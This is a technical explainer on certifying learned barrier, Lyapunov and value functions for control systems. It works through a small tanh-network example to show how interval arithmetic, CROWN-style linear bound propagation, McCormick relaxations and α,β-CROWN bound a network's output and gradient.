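# Bounding a neural network's gradient to certify the time derivative of learned value and barrier functions

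## What has to be proved about a learned value or barrier function?

In control theory, a certificate function is a scalar function of a system's state whose behaviour along trajectories proves that the system is safe or stable. Engineers have traditionally derived such functions by hand, by polynomial optimisation, or by solving an equation numerically on a grid. Polynomial methods generally need polynomial dynamics, and grids grow exponentially with the number of state variables, so many researchers now train a neural network to be the certificate. Training only pushes the network towards the required conditions at the sampled states, but relying on the network as a certificate requires proving them at every state in a region. The most difficult condition is on how fast the network's output changes as the system moves. That rate depends on the network's gradient, so the proof needs guaranteed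 bounds on the gradient over whole regions of states.

### Sets that trajectories cannot leave

Consider a system whose state x is a list of numbers. The running example of Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, is a car on a race track, with five of them: two coordinates of position, the heading, the speed and the turn rate. A controller chooses an input from the state, and the laws of motion turn state and input into a rate of change. Fix the controller, and the two combine into a single equation, the closed-loop system

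ẋ = f(x),

where ẋ is the time derivative of the state.

The designer specifies a safe set of acceptable states (for the car, those on the track and within the speed limits). A car in the safe set can still be about to leave it, for example when it is heading for the wall at full speed. The designer therefore wants a smaller set inside the safe set that is forward invariant, meaning that every trajectory that starts in it remains in it for all later time. Every state in such a set is a safe place to start.

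Checking this definition directly would mean following infinitely many trajectories forever. A certificate function replaces that task with a condition that one can check state by state, and the chain rule is what makes the replacement possible. Let h be a differentiable function of the state, and let C be the set where h(x) ≥ 0. Along a trajectory x(t), the number h(x(t)) changes at the rate

ḣ = Σᵢ (∂h/∂xᵢ) · ẋᵢ = ∇h(x)·f(x).

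Control theorists call this the Lie derivative of h along f. The right-hand side contains no trajectory and no time, only the current state.

In 1942 Mitio Nagumo found when such a set is invariant, in a German paper that Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. In the modern form of his theorem, C is forward invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every point of the boundary h = 0, provided that ∇h is nonzero there. If ∇h is zero on the boundary, the inequality can hold even though C is not invariant. For example, if h(x) = −x² and ẋ = 1, then C is the single point 0. The inequality holds there because ḣ = −2x = 0, but the trajectory leaves C at once.

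### Barrier, Lyapunov and value functions

The boundary of a set that a neural network defines is an awkward object, known only implicitly and often of complicated shape. Barrier functions in the style that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey extend the condition from the boundary to the whole set:

∇h(x)·f(x) + αh(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

with α a positive constant. This is the derivative condition for a barrier, and its left-hand side is the derivative margin, q(x). (Ames and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function of h that passes through zero in place of αh, and they treat systems whose input is still free, where at least one admissible input must satisfy the inequality. With a fixed controller there is nothing left to choose.)

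It takes one line to see why the condition works. Multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate along a trajectory: the result is e^(αt)(ḣ + αh) = e^(αt)q, which is non-negative as long as the trajectory is in C. So

h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−αt) h(x(0)).

A trajectory that starts with h positive may approach the boundary of C, but it never reaches it in finite time, so it cannot leave C. For a trajectory that starts on the boundary, the proof relies on Nagumo's theorem and therefore requires ∇h to be nonzero.

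The constant α sets how fast h may fall relative to its current value. Deep inside C, where h is large, the system may approach the boundary quickly, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the boundary. Without the term αh, the condition would be ḣ ≥ 0 throughout C. That would also make every smaller set {h ≥ c} invariant, and Ames and colleagues reject it as needlessly strict.

A barrier must also be negative at every unsafe state, so that C lies inside the safe set. This condition involves only the values of h. Some papers reverse all the signs. For example, *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) requires a barrier B to be positive on unsafe states and at most zero on initial ones, with a negative Lie derivative where B = 0. Setting B = −h converts between the two conventions,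 up to the strictness of the inequalities.

Lyapunov functions do for stability what barriers do for safety. A Lyapunov function V is zero at an equilibrium x* and positive everywhere else, and its derivative condition is

∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −κV(x)

for some κ > 0. By the same one-line argument V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt), so trajectories converge to x* from any forward invariant region on which the condition holds. Such a region is part of the equilibrium's region of attraction. The margin here is q = −∇V·f − κV.

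Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis derives a certificate from an optimal control problem. It starts with a function l(x), typically the signed distance to the failure states, that is negative at those states and non-negative elsewhere. The value V(x) is the smallest l along the system's trajectory from x under optimal control. If V(x) is negative, no control avoids failure, so the set V ≥ 0 is the largest safe set, as Wang and colleagues point out. The exact V solves a partial differential equation. A network trained on that equation only approximates the solution, so a proof must hold for the network itself.

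### A one-dimensional example

A system with a single state variable is enough to show every step of the mathematics. Let

ẋ = −x, N(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1), h(x) = N(x) − 1, α = 1,

with the interval [−1, 1] as the region over which to prove the condition. N is a genuine neural network, if a tiny one: a single hidden layer with two tanh neurons, whose outputs enter with weights +1 and −1. Its graph is a symmetric bump with its peak at zero. The set h ≥ 0 is about [−0.96, 0.96], which fits inside the region. The derivative margin is

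q(x) = −x·N′(x) + N(x) − 1, where N′(x) = 1/cosh²(x + 1) − 1/cosh²(x − 1).

| x | h(x) | ḣ(x) | q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.523 | 0 | 0.523 |
| ±0.5 | 0.367 | 0.303 | 0.670 |
| ±0.96 | 0.001 | 0.885 | 0.886 |
| ±1 | −0.036 | 0.929 | 0.893 |

The smallest value of q on the region is 2·tanh(1) − 1 ≈ 0.523, at x = 0. The derivative condition therefore holds with a clear margin, even on the two small intervals near ±1 where h is negative and the condition is not required to hold. A person can see that ḣ is never negative because the system always moves towards zero, which is uphill on the bump. A verifier has to establish the result by arithmetic that would work equally well for a network with thousands of neurons and no visible shape.

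### Why bounds on the output are not enough

Much of the early work on neural network verification bounded the range of a network's output over a set of inputs. Such bounds are enough for systems that move in discrete steps, x_{t+1} = f(x_t). *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses the Lyapunov condition V(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t) ≤ −κV(x_t). *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses the invariance condition that V(x) ≤ 0 implies V(f(x)) ≤ 0, with negative values on the safe side. Both conditions compare the network's output at two successive states. A verifier can treat the comparison as a single function, in which the network appears twice with the dynamics in between, and bound that function's output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*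 (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sets up discrete-time Lyapunov conditions this way for α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors.

In continuous time there is no next state to compare with, and bounds on the values of h, however tight, do not bound its slope. Suppose we estimate the time derivative by bounding h(x) and h(x + δf(x)) for a short step δ and dividing the difference by δ. If each value is known separately only to within ε, the quotient is uncertain by 2ε/δ, which grows without limit as δ shrinks.

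A small change to the running example makes this concrete. Let

h̃(x) = h(x) + 0.01·sin²(100πx).

The new function never differs from h by more than 0.01, but the slope of the extra term is π·sin(200πx), which varies between −3.14 and 3.14, several times the steepest slope of h. At x = 0.5025 the margin falls from 0.67 to about −0.90, so the derivative condition fails.

A continuous-time verifier therefore has to bound ∇h itself. For this reason, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends the bounding of outputs to gradients. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extends α,β-CROWN in the same way for Lyapunov functions. Earlier continuous-time work mostly checked the exact condition with SMT solvers, programs that decide whether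 a logical formula over the real numbers has a solution. These solvers scale poorly to large networks.

### Why testing many states is not enough

The function h̃ also shows why testing sampled states can't prove the condition. Suppose an engineer evaluates the margin at 201 states from −1 to 1, spaced 0.01 apart. The extra term and its slope are both exactly zero at each of these states, so the engineer finds the same margins as for h, none below 0.523, even though the condition fails between the tested states. A finer grid would reveal the failure for this function, but the same problem would occur on that grid if the extra term oscillated faster.

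A certificate must hold for the particular network it covers, even if training seldom produces anything so contrived. Samples amount to a proof only with a guaranteed limit on how much q can vary between them. The number of samples in a grid also grows quickly with dimension. With 100 points per axis, a grid for the five-dimensional car has ten billion points.

Training losses have the same weakness, as Kranzlmüller and colleagues note, because they evaluate the network at finitely many points. Searching for violations by gradient descent works much better than random sampling because it moves toward the worst states, but it explores only the neighbourhood of its starting points. Clement and colleagues warn that such a search may report no violation while unsafe states remain elsewhere, so they use a formal verifier for the final check in their training procedure.

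### Sound, complete and unknown

A verifier that returns an answer can go wrong in two directions, and the field has a word for avoiding each. In the definitions of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a verifier is sound if the property really holds whenever the verifier reports that it holds. It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and reports a violation only where there is one. (Usage varies a little: *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts the genuineness of counterexamples as part of soundness.)

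A verifier must be sound, because an unsound "verified" result proves no more than a passed test does. It need not be complete, and most practical verifiers give up some completeness for speed by replacing the true range of q with a larger range that is faster to compute. If a verifier derives q ≥ 0.1 for the running example, the proof is finished, although the true minimum is 0.523. If it derives only q ≥ −0.2, the bound is still correct, but the result is "unknown" because the negative number may come from a real violation or from a loose bound. α,β-CROWN returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and it returns "unknown" when its time budget runs out before it has settled every part of the region.

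A counterexample falsifies the certificate with its particular α, but the system may still be safe. Here, the set where h̃ ≥ 0 is still an interval around zero, and trajectories of ẋ = −x that start in it stay there, although this cannot be proved using h̃ with α = 1. Ames and colleagues show that, in general, if a closed and bounded set {h ≥ 0} is forward invariant and ∇h does not vanish on its boundary, then the barrier condition holds for some α, which may be a function of h rather than a constant.

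### The steps of a proof

To prove a derivative condition over a box of states (a product of intervals, one per state variable), a verifier usually first searches for a counterexample by running gradient descent on q from many starting states, since a single violation disproves the condition without any need to compute bounds. If the search finds nothing, the verifier encloses each nonlinear operation in the network between two linear functions to bound h over the box. It does the same for the operations that compute the gradient by the chain rule, which gives bounds on ∇h, and it bounds the dynamics f separately or as part of the same computation. It then multiplies the gradient by the dynamics and adds αh, using these bounds, to get a lower bound on q. If that bound is non-negative, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise the verifier splits the box in two and bounds q on each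 half, where the linear enclosures are tighter. It keeps splitting until every piece either has a non-negative lower bound on q or lies entirely where h is negative and the condition does not apply, or until it finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

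## How does a verifier bound a network's output over a region?

The proof first bounds h itself, using a technique that later bounds the gradient too. On the box [−0.5, 0.5] of the running example, h ranges from 0.367 at the two ends to 0.523 at the centre, so a good method should give bounds close to those values.

### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of numbers, by rules that make each result contain every possible value. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and their difference is [a − d, b − c]. A product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints. For an increasing function such as tanh, it is enough to evaluate the two endpoints. One pass through the network with these rules, from input to output, gives a range for h:

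| Quantity | Range for x in [−0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|
| x + 1 | [0.5, 1.5] |
| x − 1 | [−1.5, −0.5] |
| tanh(x + 1) | [0.462, 0.905] |
| tanh(x − 1) | [−0.905, −0.462] |
| N(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) | [0.924, 1.810] |
| h(x) = N(x) − 1 | [−0.076, 0.810] |

The range is correct, but it is more than five times as wide as the true one, and its lower end is negative although h is positive on the whole box. The error enters at the subtraction. The lower end of the difference, 0.924, is the sum of tanh(x + 1) at x = −0.5 and −tanh(x − 1) at x = +0.5. Each term is 0.462 at its own point, but no single state produces both values. The calculation combines them because, after the first few steps, it contains only ranges and no longer includes the fact that both tanh terms depend on the same x.

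This is the dependency problem. The simplest example is x − x, which is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] on this box. The problem occurs throughout a neural network because all the neurons in a layer share the same inputs, and the excess width passes on to the next layer. The excess width also grows with the size of the box. On the full region [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives h ≥ −1, while the true minimum is −0.036.

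### Enclosing an activation between two lines

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x by bounding it with linear functions of x, where interval arithmetic uses only numbers. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so they cause no error, but each activation function needs a linear relaxation, meaning one line that stays below the function and one that stays above it. No useful pair of lines encloses tanh or ReLU on the whole real axis, so the verifier first finds a range [l, u] for the neuron's input, called its pre-activation range, and chooses lines that need to be valid only on that range.

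For the ReLU function max(0, y) there are three cases. If l ≥ 0, the function equals y on the range, and if u ≤ 0 it equals 0, so a single line is exact in both cases. If the range contains zero in its interior, the best upper line joins the two endpoints of the graph:

max(0, y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

Any line αⱼy with a slope αⱼ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line. (These slopes have nothing to do with the constant α in the derivative condition. The literature happens to use the same letter for both, and here the slopes carry an index j for the neuron.)

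In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) extended the technique from ReLU to tanh and other curved functions with a method called CROWN. The graph of tanh bends downwards for positive y, so on a positive range the secant, the line through the two endpoints, lies below the curve, and the tangent at any point of the range lies above it. For negative y the graph bends upwards, so the secant lies above and the tangent below. On a range that contains zero, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at a point to the right of zero, which the verifier finds by binary search. The lower line runs from the right endpoint to a tangent point left of zero, found the same way. If either tangent point would fall outside the range, the verifier uses the secant for that line instead.

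Narrow pre-activation ranges give close lines, since any smooth curve looks straight at a small enough scale.

### The backward pass

The verifier represents the calculation as a computation graph, in which each node is one elementary operation and each edge passes a result to the next node. Besides the network, the graph can include the dynamics, the controller and the arithmetic that combines them, and the same algorithm applies to all of it.

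Bounds on the output F come from working through this graph in reverse. Suppose that the verifier has already reached a layer with outputs zⱼ and has the lower bound

F ≥ Σⱼ aⱼzⱼ + b,

where zⱼ = σ(yⱼ) for an activation function σ. Let the lower line of neuron j be sⱼyⱼ + tⱼ and its upper line Sⱼyⱼ + Tⱼ. The verifier now replaces each zⱼ by one of these lines, and the sign of its coefficient determines which:

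- if aⱼ ≥ 0, then aⱼzⱼ ≥ aⱼ(sⱼyⱼ + tⱼ), so the lower line is the right one;
- if aⱼ < 0, then aⱼzⱼ ≥ aⱼ(Sⱼyⱼ + Tⱼ), because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality, and the upper line is the right one.

The bound is now linear in the yⱼ. Each yⱼ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, yⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢzᵢ + cⱼ, and substituting this sum is exact. The coefficient of zᵢ becomes Σⱼ aⱼŝⱼWⱼᵢ, where ŝⱼ is the slope of the line assigned to neuron j. This coefficient adds up contributions that reach the same node by different paths, so those with opposite signs cancel, which does not happen in interval arithmetic.

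When the verifier has repeated this for every layer, it has a bound F(x) ≥ a·x + b in terms of the state alone. The minimum of a linear function over a box needs no search. Each coordinate takes its lower end if its coefficient is positive and its upper end if it is negative:

min F ≥ Σᵢ (aᵢℓᵢ if aᵢ ≥ 0, otherwise aᵢuᵢ) + b,

where [ℓᵢ, uᵢ] is the box's range for state variable i. Making the opposite choice at every neuron gives an upper bound on F, which is the form that Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, use to limit how steep a network can be.

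The pre-activation ranges must also be computed. For the first layer, they follow exactly from the box. For a neuron deeper in the network, Li and colleagues recommend in their tutorial treating its input yⱼ as the output and running the same backward pass from there. This procedure is recursive, and it ends because every path leads back to the box. It also accounts for most of the computation. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that running a pass for every neuron takes on the order of m²n³ operations for m layers of n neurons. That was still fast enough to handle a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, at a time when an exact SMT-based method could take hours on 300 neurons.

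### The example on [−0.5, 0.5]

Write y₁ = x + 1 and y₂ = x − 1, with z₁ = tanh(y₁) and z₂ = tanh(y₂). The backward pass starts from the exact equation

h = z₁ − z₂ − 1.

The pre-activation ranges are [0.5, 1.5] for y₁ and [−1.5, −0.5] for y₂, and tanh equals ±0.4621 and ±0.9051 at their endpoints.

The coefficient of z₁ is +1, so z₁ needs its lower line. The range of y₁ is positive, where the lower line is the secant. Its slope is (0.9051 − 0.4621)/(1.5 − 0.5) = 0.4430, which gives

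z₁ ≥ 0.4621 + 0.4430(y₁ − 0.5) = 0.4430y₁ + 0.2406.

The coefficient of z₂ is −1, so z₂ needs its upper line. The range of y₂ is negative, where the upper line is again the secant, with the same slope by symmetry:

z₂ ≤ −0.4621 + 0.4430(y₂ + 0.5) = 0.4430y₂ − 0.2406.

Putting both lines into the equation for h, and then x + 1 and x − 1 for y₁ and y₂, gives

h ≥ 0.4430(x + 1) + 0.2406 − 0.4430(x − 1) + 0.2406 − 1
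 = (0.4430 − 0.4430)x + 0.8860 + 0.4812 − 1
 = 0.367.

The two slopes cancel, so the bound no longer depends on x and its minimum over the box is 0.367, which is the true minimum of h. For the upper bound, the verifier can use the tangents at y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −1, where tanh is ±0.7616 and has slope 0.4200. These give z₁ ≤ 0.7616 + 0.4200x and z₂ ≥ −0.7616 + 0.4200x. The slopes cancel again, so h ≤ 2 × 0.7616 − 1 = 0.523, which is the true maximum.

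| Method | Lower bound on h | Upper bound on h |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.076 | 0.810 |
| Linear bound propagation | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| True range | 0.367 | 0.523 |

Exact bounds are unusual. This one is exact because tanh(x + 1) and −tanh(x − 1) are both concave over the whole box, so each meets its secant at both ends, and the minimum of h is also at the ends. On [0.5, 1.5], which is outside the example's region, the range of x − 1 contains zero, so the upper line for z₂ no longer meets the curve at both ends. Linear bound propagation then gives h ≥ −0.494, while the true minimum is −0.476 and the interval bound is −0.557. In a deep network, such gaps accumulate from layer to layer.

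### Products and the McCormick inequalities

The layers of an ordinary network never multiply two varying quantities together. The dynamics often do, and the margin always does, since it contains the product of the gradient and f. A verifier therefore needs a linear relaxation of a product pr as well. If p lies in [p_L, p_U] and r in [r_L, r_U], the McCormick relaxation consists of four inequalities:

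pr ≥ r_L·p + p_L·r − p_L·r_L
pr ≥ r_U·p + p_U·r − p_U·r_U
pr ≤ r_L·p + p_U·r − p_U·r_L
pr ≤ r_U·p + p_L·r − p_L·r_U

Each inequality comes from expanding and rearranging a product of two non-negative factors. The first comes from (p − p_L)(r − r_L) ≥ 0, for example, and the third from (p_U − p)(r − r_L) ≥ 0. The inequalities are the tightest linear bounds that the two ranges allow. The backward pass carries one lower and one upper bound through each node, so from each pair it uses either one inequality or a weighted average of both.

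The choice matters more than one might expect. Take p = r = x on [−0.5, 0.5], so that the product is x² and its true minimum is 0. The first inequality becomes x² ≥ −x − 0.25, whose minimum over the box is −0.75. The second becomes x² ≥ x − 0.25, with the same minimum. Both are worse than interval arithmetic, which gives −0.25. The average of the two is x² ≥ −0.25, which draws level. Linear relaxation is thus not automatically the better method on every operation, and even the best average here leaves a gap of 0.25. (A verifier that recognises x² as a square can relax it as a single curve and avoid the problem.)

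### What α and β add

The freedom in the lower line of a ReLU raises the question of which slope to use. CROWN's rule is to make the area between the line and the function as small as possible, which means αⱼ = 1 if u ≥ |l| and αⱼ = 0 otherwise. That rule considers one neuron at a time, and the best slope depends on the rest of the calculation. Consider

F(x) = max(0, x) − x/2 on [−1, 1].

F equals |x|/2, so its minimum is 0. With the lower line α₁x, the bound is F ≥ (α₁ − ½)x, whose minimum over the box is −|α₁ − ½|. CROWN's rule sets α₁ = 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.5, while α₁ = ½ gives the true minimum of 0.

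The final bound depends on the slopes, so a verifier can improve it by gradient ascent on them, as in training a network. This method is called α-CROWN. The tangent points for tanh can also be chosen, because a tangent anywhere in the range is valid.

The β parameters belong to a different operation, splitting on neurons. Branch-and-bound can take a ReLU neuron whose range contains zero and consider the cases y ≥ 0 and y < 0 separately, so that the ReLU is exactly linear in each. But the backward pass ends with a minimum over the whole box, including states that belong to the other case. In the example above, the case x ≥ 0 has F = x/2, and the minimum of x/2 over [−1, 1] is −0.5, at x = −1, where x ≥ 0 does not hold.

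Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, bring the condition into the bound with a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0. Wherever x ≥ 0, the product βx is non-negative, so subtracting it can only lower the expression:

F ≥ x/2 − βx.

With β = ½ the right-hand side is 0, the exact minimum. For x < 0 the verifier adds βx to −x/2, and β = ½ again gives 0. With a single input, the verifier could cut the box in half instead. But for a neuron deep inside a network, the states with y ≥ 0 form an irregular region that no box describes, so the verifier adds ∓βy to the bound when the backward pass reaches that neuron.

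Every choice of slopes in [0, 1] and of non-negative multipliers gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the gradient ascent after a few steps. Poor optimisation may loosen the bound but can't make it invalid. Wang and colleagues also prove that, for fixed pre-activation ranges, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear-programming solver that uses all the lines of the ReLU relaxation at once. The calculation runs on a graphics processor, which such solvers do not use well. If the verifier tunes the pre-activation ranges too, it can find a tighter bound than the solver. In their tests on a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits, CROWN alone proved robustness for 15.8% of 1,000 images. β-CROWN with neuron splitting proved it for 72.7%, and attacks on the classifier showed that no sound method could exceed 73.2%.

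For ReLU networks, splitting every undecided neuron eventually proves or disproves the property, so the method is complete. According to MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, that guarantee covers only networks whose nonlinearities are all piecewise linear. A tanh neuron remains curved on both sides of a split. In control problems, α,β-CROWN commonly splits the box of states instead. No multiplier is needed then, because the endpoints of the smaller box already express the split.

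### From CROWN to α,β-CROWN

CROWN generalised Fast-Lin, a method for ReLU networks whose upper and lower lines had to be parallel. Letting the two slopes differ improved the certified bounds by up to 26% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The auto_LiRPA library then extended the backward pass from layered networks to arbitrary computation graphs, which makes the method usable for control. α-CROWN followed in 2020 and β-CROWN in 2021, and the verifier that combined them won the 2021 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Later additions include linear constraints that tighten the relaxation (GCP-CROWN and BICCOS) and a branching method for nonlinearities other than ReLU (GenBaB).

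α,β-CROWN also won the 2026 competition, whose results Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. A tool scores up to 100 points per benchmark, relative to the best tool on it. α,β-CROWN scored 2344.0 of a possible 2400 on the regular track and all 600 on the extended track. It settled 3,164 of the regular track's 3,373 problems, with one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. The runner-up was close, at 2278.6 and 574.0 points. That was Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months, largely by having an AI coding assistant write it, and which also tunes the slopes of its ReLU relaxations.

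Another entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN once each, without any splitting. It proved 544 properties on the regular track, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The comparison is rough, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer benchmarks, but most of α,β-CROWN's proofs evidently needed more than one pass of bounds.

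The ranking is only indirect evidence of how well a tool would verify a continuous-time certificate. One benchmark, cersyve, consists of learned safety certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. But its designers merged the certificate, controller and dynamics into a single network for each problem, and the tools had to bound that network's outputs, not its gradient.

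## How are bounds carried through the network's gradient?

A network's gradient is also computed, so a verifier can bound it with the same backward pass that bounds the output. The gradient contains products of two varying quantities, which the McCormick relaxation bounds, and one new operation, the derivative of the activation function.

Take a network with n layers of weights,

N(x) = Wₙσ(… σ(W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) …) + bₙ,

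and let yᵢ be the list of pre-activations in layer i. By the chain rule,

∇N(x) = Wₙ Δₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ Δ₁ W₁,

where Δᵢ is a diagonal matrix with the activation derivatives σ′(yᵢ) on its diagonal. The weight matrices are constants, so the gradient depends on the state only through the Δᵢ.

In the running example W₁ is a column of two ones and W₂ is the row (1, −1). The product is

N′(x) = tanh′(x + 1) − tanh′(x − 1).

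This is the formula from the first section, because tanh′(y) = 1 − tanh²(y) = 1/cosh²(y). The barrier h = N − 1 has the same gradient as N.

### Adding the gradient to the computation graph

Training software finds gradients by automatic differentiation. It walks through the computation graph from output to input and applies the chain rule at each node. Shi and colleagues use the same walk to extend the graph. They keep the original nodes and add, for each hidden layer, a node for Δᵢ, which takes yᵢ as its input, and a node for the partial product

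Jₙ = Wₙ, Jᵢ = Jᵢ₊₁ΔᵢWᵢ.

Each Jᵢ holds the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the values entering layer i, and J₁ is the whole gradient.

Training evaluates these nodes at one state at a time, while a verifier relaxes them over a whole box of states. The verifier starts the backward pass at J₁ and works through the gradient nodes. When the relaxation of a Δᵢ depends on yᵢ, the pass continues from yᵢ through the original network to x. The verifier bounds the entries of each Jᵢ the same way it bounds the pre-activations, running a separate backward pass for each Jᵢ and starting with the one nearest the end of the network.

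The method doesn't require the network to be a simple stack of layers, so it also works for convolutional networks. Shi and colleagues built their implementation on auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN. In 2025, Li and colleagues added gradient operations to α,β-CROWN, including those for tanh and sigmoid.

### The gradient of the running example

With one hidden layer, the only J that multiplies a Δ is the constant W₂, so the products are linear in Δ and the derivative tanh′ is the only new operation. Interval arithmetic on [−0.5, 0.5] goes as follows.

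| Quantity | Range for x in [−0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|
| x + 1 | [0.5, 1.5] |
| x − 1 | [−1.5, −0.5] |
| tanh′(x + 1) | [0.181, 0.786] |
| tanh′(x − 1) | [0.181, 0.786] |
| N′(x) | [−0.606, 0.606] |

This is the exact range of N′, even though the same method gave a poor result for h. As x increases, tanh′(x + 1) and −tanh′(x − 1) both fall, so both are largest at x = −0.5 and smallest at x = 0.5. Interval arithmetic is exact here because the worst cases it combines occur at the same state, unlike those for N.

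The interval [−0.606, 0.606] is the exact range of N′, but it allows either sign at every state, even though N′ is positive on the left half of the box and negative on the right half. This matters when the verifier multiplies the gradient by the dynamics, which also depend on x. To keep the connection between gradient and state, the verifier needs lines that enclose tanh′.

### Lines around a bell-shaped curve

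The graph of tanh′ is bell-shaped, with a peak of 1 at zero. It is concave between its inflection points at ±0.658 and convex outside them. The derivative of the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−y)) has the same shape, with a peak of 0.25 and inflection points at ±1.317, so one set of rules works for both.

Li and colleagues give these rules for a range [l, u] with l + u ≥ 0. The rules for other ranges are mirror images of these. Here z is the positive inflection point.

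| Position of the range | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| −z ≤ l and u ≤ z (middle of the bell) | secant | tangent at any point of the range |
| l ≥ z (right tail) | tangent at any point of the range | secant |
| l < z < u (both) | tangent in the tail, or secant | tangent in the middle, or secant |

When the range includes both concave and convex parts of the curve, the verifier first finds the line through the graph's left endpoint that is tangent to the curve in the right tail. If the tangent point lies beyond u, the secant is the lower line. If it lies inside the range, the tangent at any point between it and u is a valid lower line. For the upper line, the verifier finds the line through the right endpoint that is tangent to the middle of the bell at a point d. If l ≥ d, it uses the secant, and otherwise it uses a tangent at a point between 0 and d.

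For tanh′ on [0.5, 1.5], the line through the left endpoint touches the curve at about y = 0.743, so a tangent at y = 1 is a valid lower line. The line through the right endpoint touches at about 0.366. That is to the left of the range, so the upper line is the secant. This gives

0.4200 − 0.6397(y − 1) ≤ tanh′(y) ≤ 0.4836 − 0.6057(y − 1).

The term tanh′(x − 1) has the mirrored range and therefore the mirrored lines. For an upper bound on N′, the verifier takes the upper line for tanh′(x + 1) and the lower line for tanh′(x − 1):

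N′(x) ≤ (0.4836 − 0.6057x) − (0.4200 + 0.6397x) = 0.0636 − 1.2454x.

The opposite choices give N′(x) ≥ −0.0636 − 1.2454x. Over the whole box, the two lines allow values from −0.686 to 0.686, a slightly wider range than the interval. But at any single state the lines are only 0.127 apart, while the ends of the interval are 1.211 apart. At x = 0.5, for example, N′ must lie between −0.686 and −0.559, which proves that the slope there is negative. The verifier can also keep both sets of bounds and use whichever is tighter for the next step.

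Li and colleagues report that bounding tanh′ and the sigmoid derivative by composing existing relaxations is too loose in practice, though they give no figures for the difference. Composition is possible because the formulas 1 − tanh²(y) and σ(y)(1 − σ(y)) use only operations that auto_LiRPA already supported. A calculation for tanh′ on the same range shows the likely size of the difference. With the secant and midpoint tangent as bounding lines for both tanh and the square, the composed lines place tanh′(1) between 0.377 and 0.533. The dedicated lines place it between 0.420 and 0.484, an interval less than half as wide.

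The bound on the sigmoid formula can also be loose because its two factors depend on the same y. If σ(y) ranges over [0.3, 0.7], the McCormick inequalities with equal weights give an upper bound of 0.29 for the product, although σ′ never exceeds 0.25.

### Exact ranges in place of lines

A method called LightCROWN goes back to intervals and makes them as good as they can be for each neuron. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, start from the observation that the smallest and largest values of tanh′ on a range need no relaxation at all:

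- if l ≥ 0, the range of tanh′ is [tanh′(u), tanh′(l)];
- if u ≤ 0, it is [tanh′(l), tanh′(u)];
- if the range contains zero, the maximum is 1 and the minimum is the smaller of the two endpoint values.

For other smooth activations, such as Swish, the extremes of σ′ over an input range lie at the endpoints or at points where σ″ = 0. There are only a few points where σ″ = 0, so the verifier evaluates σ′ at each one inside the range and at both endpoints.

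LightCROWN then carries these ranges through the chain rule by interval arithmetic, starting from the last weight matrix. Suppose an entry of the partial product lies in [Q_L, Q_U] and the activation derivative lies in [d_L, d_U], with d_L ≥ 0 as for tanh. The lower end of their product is d_L·Q_L if Q_L is positive and d_U·Q_L if it is negative. The upper end is d_U·Q_U if Q_U is positive and d_L·Q_U if it is negative. Multiplying by the next weight matrix is ordinary interval arithmetic with constants.

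The running example uses this method to calculate the interval for N′. It also shows the method's advantage over lines, since the tangent to tanh′ at y = 1 falls to 0.100 at the right end of the range, while tanh′ never goes below 0.181 on that range. Intervals are therefore better than lines when someone needs only the smallest and largest values of the derivative.

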